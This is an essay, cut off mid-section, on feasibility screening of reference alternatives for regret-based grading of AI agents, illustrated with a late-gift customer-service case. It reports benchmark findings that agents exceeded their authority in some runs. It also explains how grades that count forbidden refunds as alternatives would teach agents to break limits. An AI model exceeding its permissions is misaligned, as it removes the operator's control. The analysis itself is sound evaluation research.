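# Screening Reference Alternatives for Feasibility When Grading an AI Agent's Decisions

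## What is a reference set of alternatives, and why must its entries be feasible?

An evaluator can grade an AI agent's decision by comparing it with a list of other things the agent might have done. The comparison is fair only if the agent could have done them. A cashier who has no key to the safe makes no mistake by leaving it shut, so a grade that counts "open the safe" among the cashier's alternatives will be too harsh. Feasibility screening means deciding which proposed alternatives are feasible enough to stay on the list.

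The OECD defines an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* divides an agent into a model that interprets instructions and picks the next step, tools for looking things up or taking action, and guardrails that people set. The tools and guardrails narrow what the agent can do before the model chooses anything. Time, budget and the agent's own information narrow it further. A *limit* is any restriction that comes from permissions, tools, time, budget or information.

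A *decision point* is the moment at which an agent makes a choice, together with the state of the agent and the world at that moment. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) took 1,036 decision points from ToolSandbox, a test environment for agents that use tools over many turns. At each one, they saved the state of the environment and ran every kind of action that was legal there: asking the user something, searching, making a reversible change, or making an irreversible one. They ran 1,028 cases of asking the user but only 218 of making an irreversible change, because no irreversible change was legal at most of the decision points. An agent's alternatives can therefore be listed only for a particular decision point.

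A *reference set* is the list of alternatives against which the evaluator grades the agent's choice. Each entry needs a value. Because an action's outcome is uncertain, this is usually the *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Why did they do that?*, use the example of a driver at a parking meter, who should pay if the probability of detection times the fine is larger than the cost of parking. For example, with a 10% chance of a $60 fine, not paying costs $6 on average, so a $4 meter is worth paying. They add that one driver may know of free parking nearby and another may not, so two people at the same meter can face different lists.

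The grade is the *shortfall*, the value of the best alternative in the reference set minus the value of what the agent chose:

shortfall = (highest value in the reference set) − (value of the chosen action)

Researchers mostly call this quantity regret. The formula uses only the highest-valued alternative on the list, so one impossible option will make the grade wrong if it has the highest value, even if the other thirty are sensible. Impossible options often have high values because the person who thought of them did not have to make any trade-offs.

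*WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, uses regret to sort failures. If regret is above zero, a different action would have done better and the choice was at fault. If it is zero, no action could have avoided the failure in that physical situation. This works only if the robot can perform every candidate action. If the candidates included an impossible action that would always have prevented failure, every failure would look like a bad choice. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) applies the same condition by reserving the term "unforced regret" for cases in which a better option was available and actionable but the player did not take it.

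Expected value is a standard the evaluator chooses, and there are others. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, uses the version in which the probabilities and values are the decision maker's own, and claims only that, if this is the standard, his method measures conformity to it. For a study of insurance claims, he could not assemble a credible key of correct choices because experts are costly to consult and their judgments vary. A reference set has the same problem because someone must assign values to its entries. Screening does not solve this problem, since a list of feasible entries still gives a wrong grade if the values are wrong.

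### Grading on what the agent could have known

A good decision can turn out badly, and a bad one can turn out well. Helzner's *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of an insurer's system that must send a claim to either ordinary handling or specialist review. A claim may look routine on all the evidence and then deteriorate for reasons nobody could have foreseen. The system may also mishandle a claim that happens to settle cheaply. Similarly, *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2024) says that driving home drunk is a bad decision even if the driver arrives safely. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) state the principle that information which arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality.

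People find it hard to ignore outcomes when they judge decisions. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions with the odds stated, including a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients, and asked them to rate each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). A physician's decision to operate received an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. The sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery cases online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a gap of between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. The gap was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

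Baron and Hershey also found that, in gambles for money, subjects rated the thinking behind a choice more highly when the option *not* chosen turned out poorly. Luck can therefore affect a grade through the alternatives in the reference set as well as through the choice itself, so the evaluator has to value both by what the agent could have known beforehand.

Outcomes still carry some evidence. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that a judge who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can learn something about it from the result, and that results from a series of similar decisions provide some evidence about the odds. A single result provides little. Liu and colleagues ran each legal action once per saved state, and they note that each run gives an observed outcome, not an expected value. A ranking based on single runs can put the options in the wrong order. The regret in *WhatIf* has a different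 problem, because its calculation uses what the failure revealed about the physical situation. That is useful for training the robot's next attempt, but it doesn't show that the robot chose badly given what it knew at the time.

### Doable, and also creative

The rule that alternatives must be feasible predates AI agents and comes from decision analysis, which Ron Howard and Howard Raiffa developed to apply decision theory to real choices. Spetzler and colleagues, who write for business executives, list feasibility among the qualities of a good alternative. A feasible or "doable" alternative is one that people can implement and that is under the decision maker's control. If it isn't feasible, they write, "it doesn't belong on the list." The McCombs School of Business at the University of Texas teaches the rule in almost the same words, but it runs the course with a consultancy in the field,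 so the agreement probably reflects shared teaching more than independent support. None of these sources offers experimental evidence for the rule, but it hardly needs any, because a person cannot choose what they cannot do. Shachter and Heckerman give the example of a patient with a serious disease who would like to pick "no disease, no side effects", but who has to choose among treatments with her physician.

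Judging whether an option is "under the decision maker's control" takes a little more care than judging whether it is "doable". *The Requirements for Decision Quality* separates alternatives, which define what we can do, from information, which covers what we know or believe but cannot control. An agent that asks a manager for help controls whether it asks but not how the manager answers, so the answer is an uncertainty, and the value of asking depends on the probability of each possible answer.

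The same writers also want alternatives to be creative, meaning they go beyond the obvious and the conventional, because a decision can be no better than the best alternative on the list. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, explains that even good analysis of a list of poor alternatives can only identify the best of them, as when a company debates whether to build or buy a technology and never considers a partnership.

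Spetzler and colleagues describe a corporate team that held back a strategy because it seemed "too crazy" for the firm's conservative leaders. The team's colleagues persuaded it to present the strategy anyway. The executives asked whether the firm could implement it, and the team said yes, given enough time and resources. The analysis put its potential value at four times that of any other option on the list. This is one anecdote from people who sell the method, and it doesn't show how often self-censored ideas are good. But the team did make a real mistake that Spetzler and colleagues warn against, which was screening out an option because it guessed that leaders would veto it.

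In another of their stories, the limit was real. An oil company's engineers wanted to extract bitumen from a remote site and refine it there, and the board rejected the plan, partly because it did not fit the capital budget. The board then asked for more alternatives. The best, which nobody would have found by arguing about the first plan, was to use the new extraction technology and pay others to do the refining.

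So the two requirements are in tension. People who try hard to be creative will propose things that cannot be done, and people who try hard to be realistic will reject things that can. The Decision Education Foundation's *Creative Alternatives*, a teaching page, lists both considering alternatives that are not doable and accepting unnecessary limits among its traps. In grading, these become the two errors of screening. An alternative is *wrongly kept* if it is infeasible but passes the screen, and *wrongly dropped* if it is feasible but the screen removes it. A wrongly kept entry can lead the grader to blame the agent for not doing the impossible, while a wrongly dropped one can hide a real mistake.

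Both errors are harder to notice in grading than in planning. If a firm picks an infeasible plan, somebody finds the problem when they try to carry it out, but nobody tries to carry out an infeasible alternative in an evaluator's reference set. As a decision-analysis text from the University of Tulsa (2016) points out, we cannot see what would have happened if the decision maker had chosen a rejected alternative.

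Some computing tasks avoid this problem. In *COUNTERMEM* (2026), a method for giving language agents a memory of their mistakes, a generator proposes up to four small changes to a failed action, such as a different condition in a database query, and a test suite or proof checker then checks each one. A useless proposal wastes only one run. Most decisions that affect customers or money have no such checker.

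### The running case

In an invented case, a retailer's customer-service agent learns that a $300 gift, due tomorrow, has not shipped. The courier's cut-off is 15 minutes away. The agent has 12 tool calls left (each is one use of a tool, such as a database lookup) and may refund at most $100. It apologises to the customer and gives a $50 credit. That scores 40 on a 100-point scale of how well the matter ends.

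This set-up resembles practice. In *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds*, a developer on a Shopify forum describes a support agent with a hard cap of about $200 per refund and escalation to a human after repeated errors. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists handing a customer-service ticket to a human as an ordinary agent action, and BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* reports the guide's advice that agents escalate high-risk decisions such as large refunds.

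A reviewer now proposes seven alternatives. The values assume that the agent can carry each of them out.

| | Proposed alternative | Relevant fact at the decision point | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refund the full $300 | The agent's refund limit is $100 | 60 |
| B | Book an express courier | The agent has no tool for booking one | 90 |
| C | Wait for an outside supplier | The wait is two hours; the cut-off is in 15 minutes | 80 |
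| D | Search the returns log | The search takes 40 tool calls; 12 are left | 78 |
| E | Ship from the one store that has the item | The agent does not know which store that is | 85 |
| F | Ask a supervisor to book the courier | Asking takes ten minutes and works 40% of the time | 75 |
| G | Send a substitute | The substitute is in stock | 65 |

In alternative F, the result is worth 90, the same as in B, if the supervisor books the courier. If not, the agent falls back on the substitute, worth 65. The expected value is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 65 = 36 + 39 = 75, whether or not the supervisor would actually have booked the courier. An evaluator who scored F by its result would give it 90 or 65, depending on luck.

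If the reviewer grades the agent against all seven entries, the best is B, and the shortfall is 90 − 40 = 50, which looks like a serious failure on a 100-point scale. Removing B alone would only reduce the shortfall to 45, because E scores 85. It also isn't obvious why B should be removed and F kept, since both send the gift by the same courier. The difference is that B requires the agent to book the courier with a tool it doesn't have, while F only requires it to ask someone who can.

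## What makes an action one that the agent could have taken?

"Could have" has several meanings, most of which are no use for grading. Schwarz (2020) notes in *Objects of Choice* that in one sense he can play the piano even when no piano is around, and that in another sense determinism implies that people can do only what they actually do. The first sense is too loose, because it would let the reviewer keep "search the returns log" when the agent knows how to search logs but has too few tool calls left. The second is too strict, because the only entry left in any reference set would be the action the agent took, and every shortfall would be zero.

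Schwarz finds the useful meaning by comparing someone who falls out of a helicopter with a hiker who reaches a junction. The falling person will hit the ground whatever they want or believe, but which way the hiker turns depends on the hiker's beliefs and desires. Roughly, an agent can do something if some decision would bring it about and the agent would have made that decision had its beliefs or desires been suitably different. This doesn't require free will in any deep sense. Schwarz points out that AI researchers apply decision theory to artificial agents while assuming that they can predict what those agents will do.

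In the late gift case, the agent might have sent the substitute if it had cared more about a present arriving on time, but it could not have booked a courier whatever its priorities, because it had no tool for doing so.

But an agent can be wrong about what it can do. The grader then has to choose whether to judge feasibility by the facts or by what the agent believed.

### Hedden's hiker

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, divides the question of what to do into identifying the options and ranking them, and observes that philosophers have largely neglected the first stage. The neglect matters because any proposition can be ranked by expected value, even one the agent can't make true. For example, "Someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago" has a very high expected value, but nobody can now bring it about.

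Hedden wants a list of options that suits judging people by their own beliefs. Suppose you give a friend with a headache some pills that you justifiably take for painkillers, and they turn out to be rat poison. There is a sense in which you did what you ought to have done. Hedden thinks this sense of "ought" should guide people's choices, tell us when to praise or criticise them, and help us predict what rational people will do. For that, he argues, a theory of options must meet three conditions:

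- The *ability condition*: something is an option for an agent only if she is able to do it.
- The *belief condition*: it is an option only if she believes that she is able to do it.
- The *same-mind condition*: if it is an option for her, it is also an option for anyone with the same beliefs and desires.

Hedden supports the belief condition with a case about a hiker. Jane reaches a raging creek and must choose whether to ford it, head upstream to look for an easier crossing, or turn back. She is able to ford it, and that would be best because she could carry on without a detour. But the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she can get across. He says it would be bizarre to call her irrational for not fording it.

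The way expected value works supports him. "Fording the creek" includes reaching the other side, so its expected value leaves out the chance that Jane tries and fails. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 100, turning back is worth 60, drowning is worth 0, and Jane thinks she is equally likely to cross safely or drown if she tries. Fording scores 100, which is more than turning back, but *trying* to ford scores only 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, which is less.

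For the same-mind condition, Hedden adds Twin Jane, who has the same beliefs and desires as Jane but could not cross her own creek. Suppose both women turn back. If options depended on real ability, Jane would deserve criticism and her twin would not, although they had the same thoughts and did the same thing.

The obvious theories of what Jane's options are each violate at least one condition. If her options are whatever she can actually do, the theory violates the belief and same-mind conditions. If they are whatever she believes she can do, it violates the ability condition, because she may believe she can do something impossible. If they are whatever she *knows* she can do, it violates the same-mind condition, because a twin who is wrong about the creek has the same belief but not the knowledge.

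Hedden concludes that options are decisions. Jane's options are deciding to ford and deciding to turn back, rather than fording and turning back themselves. He illustrates this with the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that a person can make any decision unless she believes it would be ineffective. On that view, the decisions open to Jane depend only on her own mind, and all three conditions hold.

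### Koon's unseen bus

*Options Must Be External* (Koon, 2020) argues that the ability condition and the same-mind condition together imply that nobody ever has any options. Koon reasons that any agent, at any moment, could have an exact mental duplicate who will die in the next instant, perhaps because a bus she hasn't seen is about to hit her. Making a decision takes time, so the duplicate cannot even decide, and she therefore has no options under the ability condition. The same-mind condition gives the original agent only the options that all her duplicates have, so she has none either.

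People do have options, so one of the two conditions must be wrong. Koon keeps the ability condition, because without it we could blame people for failing to end war immediately. He therefore rejects the same-mind condition and concludes that an agent's options depend partly on the world outside its mind.

Software agents can have real duplicates like Koon's. Two copies of the same customer-service agent can have the same instructions and the same conversation, and reason in the same way, while the payment system works for only one of them. A grader who reads only the agent's reasoning cannot tell which copy could have issued a refund.

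Hedden had considered a related problem from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A demon watches someone's brain and will strike them down if they are about to make a particular decision. Hedden answered that the demands of rationality don't apply to that person. Koon replies by imagining a guardian angel who will step in only if he is about to jump into a woodchipper. He never considers jumping, but he spends his savings on lottery tickets when he could have invested them. The angel has removed one option, but he can still be criticized for choosing badly among the rest. Hedden later narrowed his answer to demons that block the option that looks best. Koon objects to that too, because a person who cannot invest can still be foolish to choose the woodchipper over the lottery tickets.

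Like the angel, a guardrail removes options from an AI agent. If a filter blocks refunds above $100 and the full refund exceeds that amount, the full refund is not an action the agent could have taken. The agent is still answerable for how it chose among the remaining options.

Koon admits a problem with his view. If an agent passes up what it wrongly believes to be its best option, it can escape criticism for a choice that looked bad given its own beliefs, because the better option was never available. He thinks no theory can avoid problems of this kind, because no ordinary agent is infallible about what it can do. He also makes an exception for inability that agents bring on themselves, as when a driver is too drunk to swerve.

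Koon also describes an alternative to the belief condition: something is an option only if the agent *ought* to believe she can do it, given her evidence. Under this version, an agent that ignores a clear notice about a tool can't use its ignorance as an excuse. Koon would prefer this version if he had to choose, but he thinks we can use the belief condition when we judge people by their beliefs and the evidence version when we judge them by their evidence. He reports that Hedden later gave up the belief condition because it could not handle uncertainty. For example, someone who believes, without being certain, that she can walk a tightrope across a canyon may have good reason to stay off it.

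### Describing the option

Part of this disagreement comes from how people describe options. Schwarz imagines someone who finds a blueberry bush but can't tell whether the berries are blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. The expected value of "eat a blueberry" leaves out the risk of poisoning, while the expected value of "eat a berry from this bush" includes it. Both describe the same act, but only the second suits a person who doesn't know what the berries are.

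*The Mystery of Agency*, another paper by Schwarz, uses this idea to deal with mistakes about ability. Jill, a doctor, seems to have an obligation to give her patient drug A, which is safe but only relieves the symptoms. Without her knowledge, someone has replaced the drug in the packet. She can no longer give drug A, so it can't be true that she ought to. Schwarz would say instead that she ought to give the drug in the packet labelled A. She can do that, and it is the sensible choice on her evidence even though it will harm the patient.

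Schwarz's example of a robot is closer to the agents at issue here. The robot wants to move left, but it thinks there is a 20% chance that something will interfere, such as a slippery floor or a glass wall, so "move left" is too strong a description of its option. Its option is to send a motor command, which it expects to move it left with probability 0.8 and leave it in place with probability 0.2. If it learns that the floor is probably slippery, it can change both probabilities to 0.5 and keep the same commands. Schwarz notes that AI researchers commonly represent options in roughly this way, and he proposes to understand all rational decisions similarly.

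Koon doesn't think that calling options "decisions" is enough by itself, because whether someone can make a given decision can also depend on outside facts, as the demon shows. Ordinary descriptions of decisions are also too coarse. A marksman aiming at a distant target controls his posture finely enough to choose among thousands of slightly different positions, but "he decides to shoot at the target" describes them all. Koon proposes that an option is a complete combination of the smallest movements an agent can control. This distinguishes all the positions, but he concedes that the full list of options would be too long for anyone to write out.

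A tool call is the counterpart of a motor command for an agent that works through software. The agent can send a request to the ordering system, but whether the goods ship depends on the system and the warehouse. Tool calls are also easier to identify precisely than muscle movements, because a computer can log exactly what the agent sent.

It is worth rewriting an entry as an attempt only when failure is likely enough to change the entry's value. Schwarz observes that people normally set aside remote possibilities, such as the chance that Jill will have a seizure before she can open the packet.

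### Four cases for a grader

A proposed alternative may or may not have been feasible in fact, and the agent may or may not have had reason to think it was. Alternative G, sending a substitute gift, can illustrate all four combinations. Suppose the agent sees a stock record, which is sometimes wrong, and believes it. The table applies four positions to the entry "send the substitute".

| Stock and record | Ability alone | Options are decisions | Ability plus evidence | Options are commands |
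|---|---|---|---|---|
| In stock, and listed | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep, with a high value |
| In stock, but not listed | Keep | Drop | Drop | Keep, with a low value |
| Out of stock, but listed | Drop | Keep | Drop | Keep, with a high value |
| Out of stock, and not listed | Drop | Drop | Drop | Keep, with a low value |

The "decisions" column follows Hedden and replaces the entry with "decide to send the substitute". This column uses Bratman's view, so the agent cannot make the decision if it believes the order would fail. If the agent only had doubts, as Jane did, it could still make the decision, but the doubts would lower its value. The "ability plus evidence" column combines the ability condition with Koon's evidence version of the belief condition. The "commands" column follows Schwarz and replaces the entry with "submit an order for the substitute".

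Under all four positions, the substitute is a serious alternative when it is in stock and listed, and the agent gets little blame when it is neither. The positions differ when the record is wrong.

If the substitute is in stock but not listed, a grader who looks only at ability will keep the entry at its full value of 65. The agent then gets a shortfall of 65 − 40 = 25 for not sending something it had good reason to think was out of stock. This is unfair in the same way as in Jane's case at the creek.

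If the substitute is listed but out of stock, a grader who requires real ability will exclude it, and the agent gets no blame for ignoring what looked like a better choice. Koon accepts this consequence. It is a serious problem for anyone who grades decisions, because the agent would have learned that the substitute was out of stock only after acting. Under Baron and Hershey's principle, such facts are irrelevant to the quality of the decision.

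Treating the option as a command avoids both results, because the shortfall then doesn't depend on whether the substitute was really on the shelf. Suppose the record is right nine times out of ten, and that if the order fails the agent can still give the $50 credit, worth 40. When the record lists the substitute, submitting an order has an expected value of 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 40 = 62.5, so the shortfall is 22.5. When the record does not list it, the expected value is 0.1 × 65 + 0.9 × 40 = 42.5, so the shortfall is only 2.5.

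This works only if the agent could have sent the command. If the ordering system refuses orders for unlisted items, the entry must be removed. Rewriting alternative B doesn't make it feasible either, because the agent has no tool for booking couriers. A sensible rule is to require that the agent could actually have taken its own step, and to use the agent's evidence to value what happens afterwards. Alternative F passes this test because the agent can ask the supervisor. An option that depends on a fact the agent doesn't know, such as which store has the gift, is harder to classify.

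### A formal test of "could have"

The grader still needs a way to tell whether the agent could have taken the step. *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, 2026) offers a precise test. It starts from *structural causal models*, in which each equation fixes the value of one variable from the values of others. To work out what would have happened if something had been different, an analyst replaces one equation with a chosen value and recalculates the rest. The analyst may do this to any variable, including one that nobody could have changed.

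Their first example shows how this can mislead. A person is supposed to abort a process when an alarm appears. Let A mean that the alarm appears, T that the person has enough time to respond, H that the person aborts, and B that something bad happens. The equations are:

H = A and T

B = not H

The alarm appeared (A is true), but the person had too little time to abort (T is false), so the person did not abort (H is false) and the harm occurred (B is true). If the analyst sets H to true by hand, B becomes false. This doesn't show that the person could have prevented the harm, because setting H by hand overrides the equation that makes aborting depend on having enough time. Chakraborty and colleagues say that the analysis should turn to whatever made the time too short, such as the speed of the automation, delays in the interface or the design of the early warning.

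They keep the causal model and add a description of what each agent can do. It has five parts:

1. *Controlled variables* are the ones an agent can set directly. The person in the example might control H but not T.
2. *Observations* are what the agent can see of the current situation.
3. *Costs* are the resources an action requires. Some resources, like time and money, run out as the agent spends them. Others, like a lock, clash if two parties try to use them at once.
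4. *Gates* are yes-or-no conditions on each action. A gate can depend on the background situation, what the agent observes, the resources that remain and the steps already taken. Rules and contracts also go here.
5. *Traces* are sequences of actions. A trace is executable if, when each action's turn comes, its gate is open and the agent can pay for it. The model recalculates the situation after every step, so one action can open or close the gate for the next.

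A state is (u, ρ, I), where u is the background situation, ρ is the resources each agent has left and I is the list of variables set so far. Agent *i* can set a variable X in that state if *i* controls X, X is not yet in I, the gate for the action is open and ρ(*i*) is enough for the action. The statement ⟨*i*⟩φ means that *i* could have brought about the result φ. It is true if at least one executable trace, made up only of *i*'s own actions, ends with φ true.

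"Could have done otherwise" therefore means that such a trace exists. The trace is a *witness*, a concrete sequence of steps, all permitted and within the agent's resources, that shows the option is feasible. In the alarm example, the gate for aborting is closed because there is too little time. The person has no executable trace that prevents the harm, so they could not have prevented it.

In the late gift example, a witness for sending the substitute might be to check the stock, place the order and tell the customer. Suppose each step takes one tool call and two minutes. If the agent starts with 12 calls and 15 minutes, it will have nine calls and nine minutes left. The option is feasible if the agent's permissions allow all three steps. A reviewer doesn't have to show that the agent considered this sequence or that it was the best way to send the substitute.

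Chakraborty and colleagues require more when the question is responsibility for a bad event. The event must have happened, the trace must prevent it, and no other trace that prevents it may have a strictly lower cost. The cost condition stops a critic from pointing to a high-cost way to prevent the event when the agent had a lower-cost one. This condition matters less for screening, where any witness is enough.

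### The pause switch

The longer example concerns options that need several people. A system under attack will suffer a loss unless somebody pauses it. Pausing requires approval from at least *k* = 3 of *n* = 5 signers while a time window is open.

In an ordinary causal model, the analyst can set "the system is paused" or "enough signers have approved" to true. Either change prevents the loss, but no signer controls either variable. Each signer controls only their own approval, which they can give once. A signer can approve if they see that the window is open and have the resources to do so.

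Suppose nobody has approved yet. A single signer could have added only one of the three required approvals, so no signer could have prevented the loss alone. Any three signers could have prevented it together, since their approvals form an executable trace. Whether the loss could have been prevented therefore depends on whose actions the trace may include. If the window had already closed, even all five signers together could not have prevented it.

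The same goes for the late gift. A grader evaluating the agent must use traces made up of the agent's own actions, such as asking the supervisor. A grader evaluating the whole customer-service operation can also include the supervisor's booking of the courier, and may find that the operation failed even though the agent did not.

### Easy to confirm, hard to rule out

Two of the results that Chakraborty and colleagues prove about their model are useful for screening. One is that giving an agent more resources never removes an option it already had, provided the gates are *monotone*, meaning that an open gate stays open when the agent has more resources and nothing else changes. The proof follows the original trace step by step, showing that the agent with more resources has enough for each step and still has the extra at the end.

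This helps when the records are incomplete. Suppose the grader knows only that the agent had between 10 and 12 tool calls left. A witness that needs nine calls works for any number in that range, and if no trace works with 12 calls, none works with fewer. The grader can therefore use the lowest plausible estimate of the agent's resources to confirm feasibility and the highest to rule it out.

The proviso matters because real rules are not always monotone. A retailer might let its agent escalate a case to a human only when it has fewer than five tool calls left. If the agent had four left but the grader generously estimated 12, the grader would wrongly conclude that the agent could not escalate. Before using this shortcut, the grader should check for rules that remove an option when the agent has plenty left.

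The other result concerns how hard it is to find a witness. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that deciding whether an executable trace of at most *k* steps brings about a given outcome is *NP-complete*. Anyone can quickly check a proposed trace by going through its steps in order and confirming that the agent controls the variable, the gate is open and the agent has enough resources. But no known method quickly answers the question in every case. Finding a trace, or showing that none exists, may mean searching through a huge number of combinations.

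The difficulty comes from search. In the proof, an agent has a row of on-off switches and a goal that depends on a logical formula about them. Actions use no resources and every gate is open, so no limit stops the agent. It still has to find a combination that satisfies the formula, and 30 switches have more than a billion combinations. Sequences of tool calls multiply in the same way. An agent that can make any of ten calls at each step has a trillion possible sequences of 12 calls.

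The result is about the worst case, and many real cases are easy. The single-signer case needed no search, because three approvals were required and one signer can give only one. The reviewer can also rule out the search of the returns log immediately, because it takes 40 calls and the agent has 12. But that rules out only one way of solving the customer's problem. To show that the agent had *no* way of getting the original gift there on time, the reviewer would have to rule out every permitted sequence of actions or find one limit that blocks them all.

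It is therefore reasonable to ask whoever proposes an alternative to supply a witness, since proving that none exists is much harder. But a missing witness doesn't prove that the option was infeasible. The proposer may not have found the right steps, and a grader who drops every such entry will wrongly drop some feasible ones. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that claims of feasibility could come with certificates that a computer can check, but their paper contains proofs and small examples and no test on real decisions.

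### What the model leaves out

The model is deterministic, so the same actions in the same situation always have the same result. It therefore can't directly represent a supervisor who agrees to book the courier 40% of the time. A grader could instead run the model once for a supervisor who agrees and once for one who refuses. Asking is feasible in both runs, and weighting their values by 0.4 and 0.6 gives 75, as before. The grader has to get these probabilities from outside the model.

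An agent may also set each variable only once, so a trace can have no more steps than there are variables left to set. The agent therefore cannot retry a failed tool call or reverse a refund unless the modeller adds a separate variable for each attempt. Resources belong to individual agents, so a budget that several agents share would need an extension, which Chakraborty and colleagues leave for later work.

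A gate can depend on what the agent sees, but the definition does not require the agent to know which trace will succeed. For example, someone who can type any four-digit code has an executable trace that opens a safe, even if they do not know the code. The model counts opening the safe as something they could have done, unless the modeller adds a gate that requires knowing the code. Chakraborty and colleagues list limits on knowledge among the possible extensions.

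The test's largest limitation is that the modeller supplies the gates and costs. The theorems guarantee that the conclusions follow from these inputs, but not that the inputs match the real system. If a modeller gives the customer-service agent a refund limit of $300 when the real limit was $100, the full refund will have a valid witness even though the agent could not have issued it. Before applying the test, someone has to find out which permissions and tools the agent had and how much time and budget remained.

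## When do permissions, tools, time and budget rule an option out?

Permissions, tools, time and budget restrict an agent in different ways, so a reviewer has to apply each differently. A lack of permission can rule out an action that would have worked. A missing tool removes one way of doing something but may leave others. Time and budget run out as the agent uses them, so whether an option fits depends on what else the agent does.

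### Permission: what the agent can do and what it may do

An agent *can* take an action if its tools and the systems around it would carry the action out. It *may* take the action if the people in charge have authorised it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short test scenarios, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent can move a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Only moving it to the trash is clearly a reasonable way to follow the instruction.

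The retailer's $100 refund limit could be a technical limit or a rule. If the payment system rejects larger refunds, the agent can't refund $300. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the agent could issue the refund but isn't allowed to. Both kinds of limit rule out Alternative A, the full refund. Chakraborty and colleagues' gates can likewise represent both technical conditions and rules.

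If A stayed on the list, the agent would lose marks for obeying the rule. With A as the only alternative, the shortfall would be 60 − 40 = 20, and the agent could have avoided it only by breaking the rule. A developer who trained the agent on such grades would teach it to ignore refund limits whenever it expected a better result. The value of 60 also covers only the outcome of this one case, not what the retailer gains from a limit that always holds, such as protection against fraud.

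An evaluator could instead keep A and subtract a penalty for breaking the rule. But then someone has to decide how large the penalty is, and a large enough benefit will outweigh any fixed penalty. A retailer may want its agent to make that trade-off, in which case the $100 is a guideline rather than a limit.

Some limits are badly chosen. A reviewer can measure how much value a limit loses by comparing the best option with and without it, and any loss counts against whoever set the limit. The refund limit did not lower the value of the best option, because the agent could have sent the substitute, worth 65, without breaking any rule.

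The shortfall also doesn't show whether the agent committed a breach. Suppose the agent had refunded the full $300 and the best permitted option was the substitute. Its shortfall would be 65 − 60 = 5, compared with 25 for an agent that stayed within its limit and gave the $50 credit. An evaluator should therefore record breaches separately. Pochampally reports that in another test, AuthorizationBench, agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. The rate in everyday use may be lower, since the test's tasks are based on real cases of agents doing so.

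An agent may also have permission to do something the user didn't request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, and recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. For example, the customer with the late gift didn't ask for a credit, but the agent was free to give one.

### Asking for approval

Many systems allow some actions only with approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that blocks some actions outright, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends everything else to a human. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working example for agents that run scientific computing jobs. By default, the agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's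 home directory or submitting a job.

For a reference set, the reviewer should drop what the rules block and keep what they allow. If an action needs approval, the entry should be "ask for approval", because that is the step the agent controls. Its value is:

value of asking = (chance of yes × value after yes) + (chance of no × value after no) − cost of the interruption

Alternative F, asking the supervisor to book the courier, works in the same way. Its value of 75 is right only if the interruption has no downside and the agent can still send the substitute if the supervisor says no. The second condition depends on the delay. If checking the stock and placing an order take two minutes each, as before, the agent will finish ordering the substitute 14 minutes after it starts to ask, one minute before the cut-off, and can tell the customer afterwards.

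If the supervisor takes 12 minutes to reply, the agent can still book the courier after a yes. After a no, it can only offer the $50 credit, worth 40, because it no longer has time to send the substitute. Asking is then worth 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60. The two extra minutes lower its value by 15 points and make it worse than sending the substitute straight away. For asking to be at least as good, the supervisor would have to agree at least half the time.

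*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) quantifies the other costs. In its model, an agent lacks some information and can search the records or ask a human. The agent pays one fee to submit a question, another when the human answers, and a third for every period the task remains unfinished. If the human is available in each period with probability *a*, the expected wait is 1/*a* periods, so the wait for a human who is available half the time averages two periods.

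In one example, there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and each period of delay costs 1. The agent should ask a human immediately if submitting a question costs no more than 1.5, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after six if it costs 60. In this model, the human eventually gives a correct answer and never refuses, so a grader has to add the chance of refusal.

These chances and delays should be those that applied at the decision point. Wang and colleagues mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that staff can adjust when the team is short-staffed. A monthly average could be badly wrong for a busy Friday evening.

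The agent also has to act once it gets a yes. Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" whenever a model ended a task with a question. Models then carried out the action in 117 of 120 cases where they had simply asked for permission, but in only a third of cases where they had asked about timing, because a plain yes didn't answer that question.

The burden of an interruption is easy to forget because it falls on somebody else. If agents ask too often, people start approving requests by reflex, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework* calls "approval fatigue". An evaluator who ignores that burden will favour agents that ask about everything.

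Current agents may ask too few questions. All ten models in Pochampally's study asked less often when they carried out tasks than when they judged a proposed action in the same scenarios. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. But every task let the model ask a question, so an evaluator shouldn't take the low rate as a sign that asking was infeasible.

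### Tools: the method and the goal

Dropping alternative B, the express courier booking, rules out only one way to meet the goal of getting the gift to the customer on time, and there may be others.

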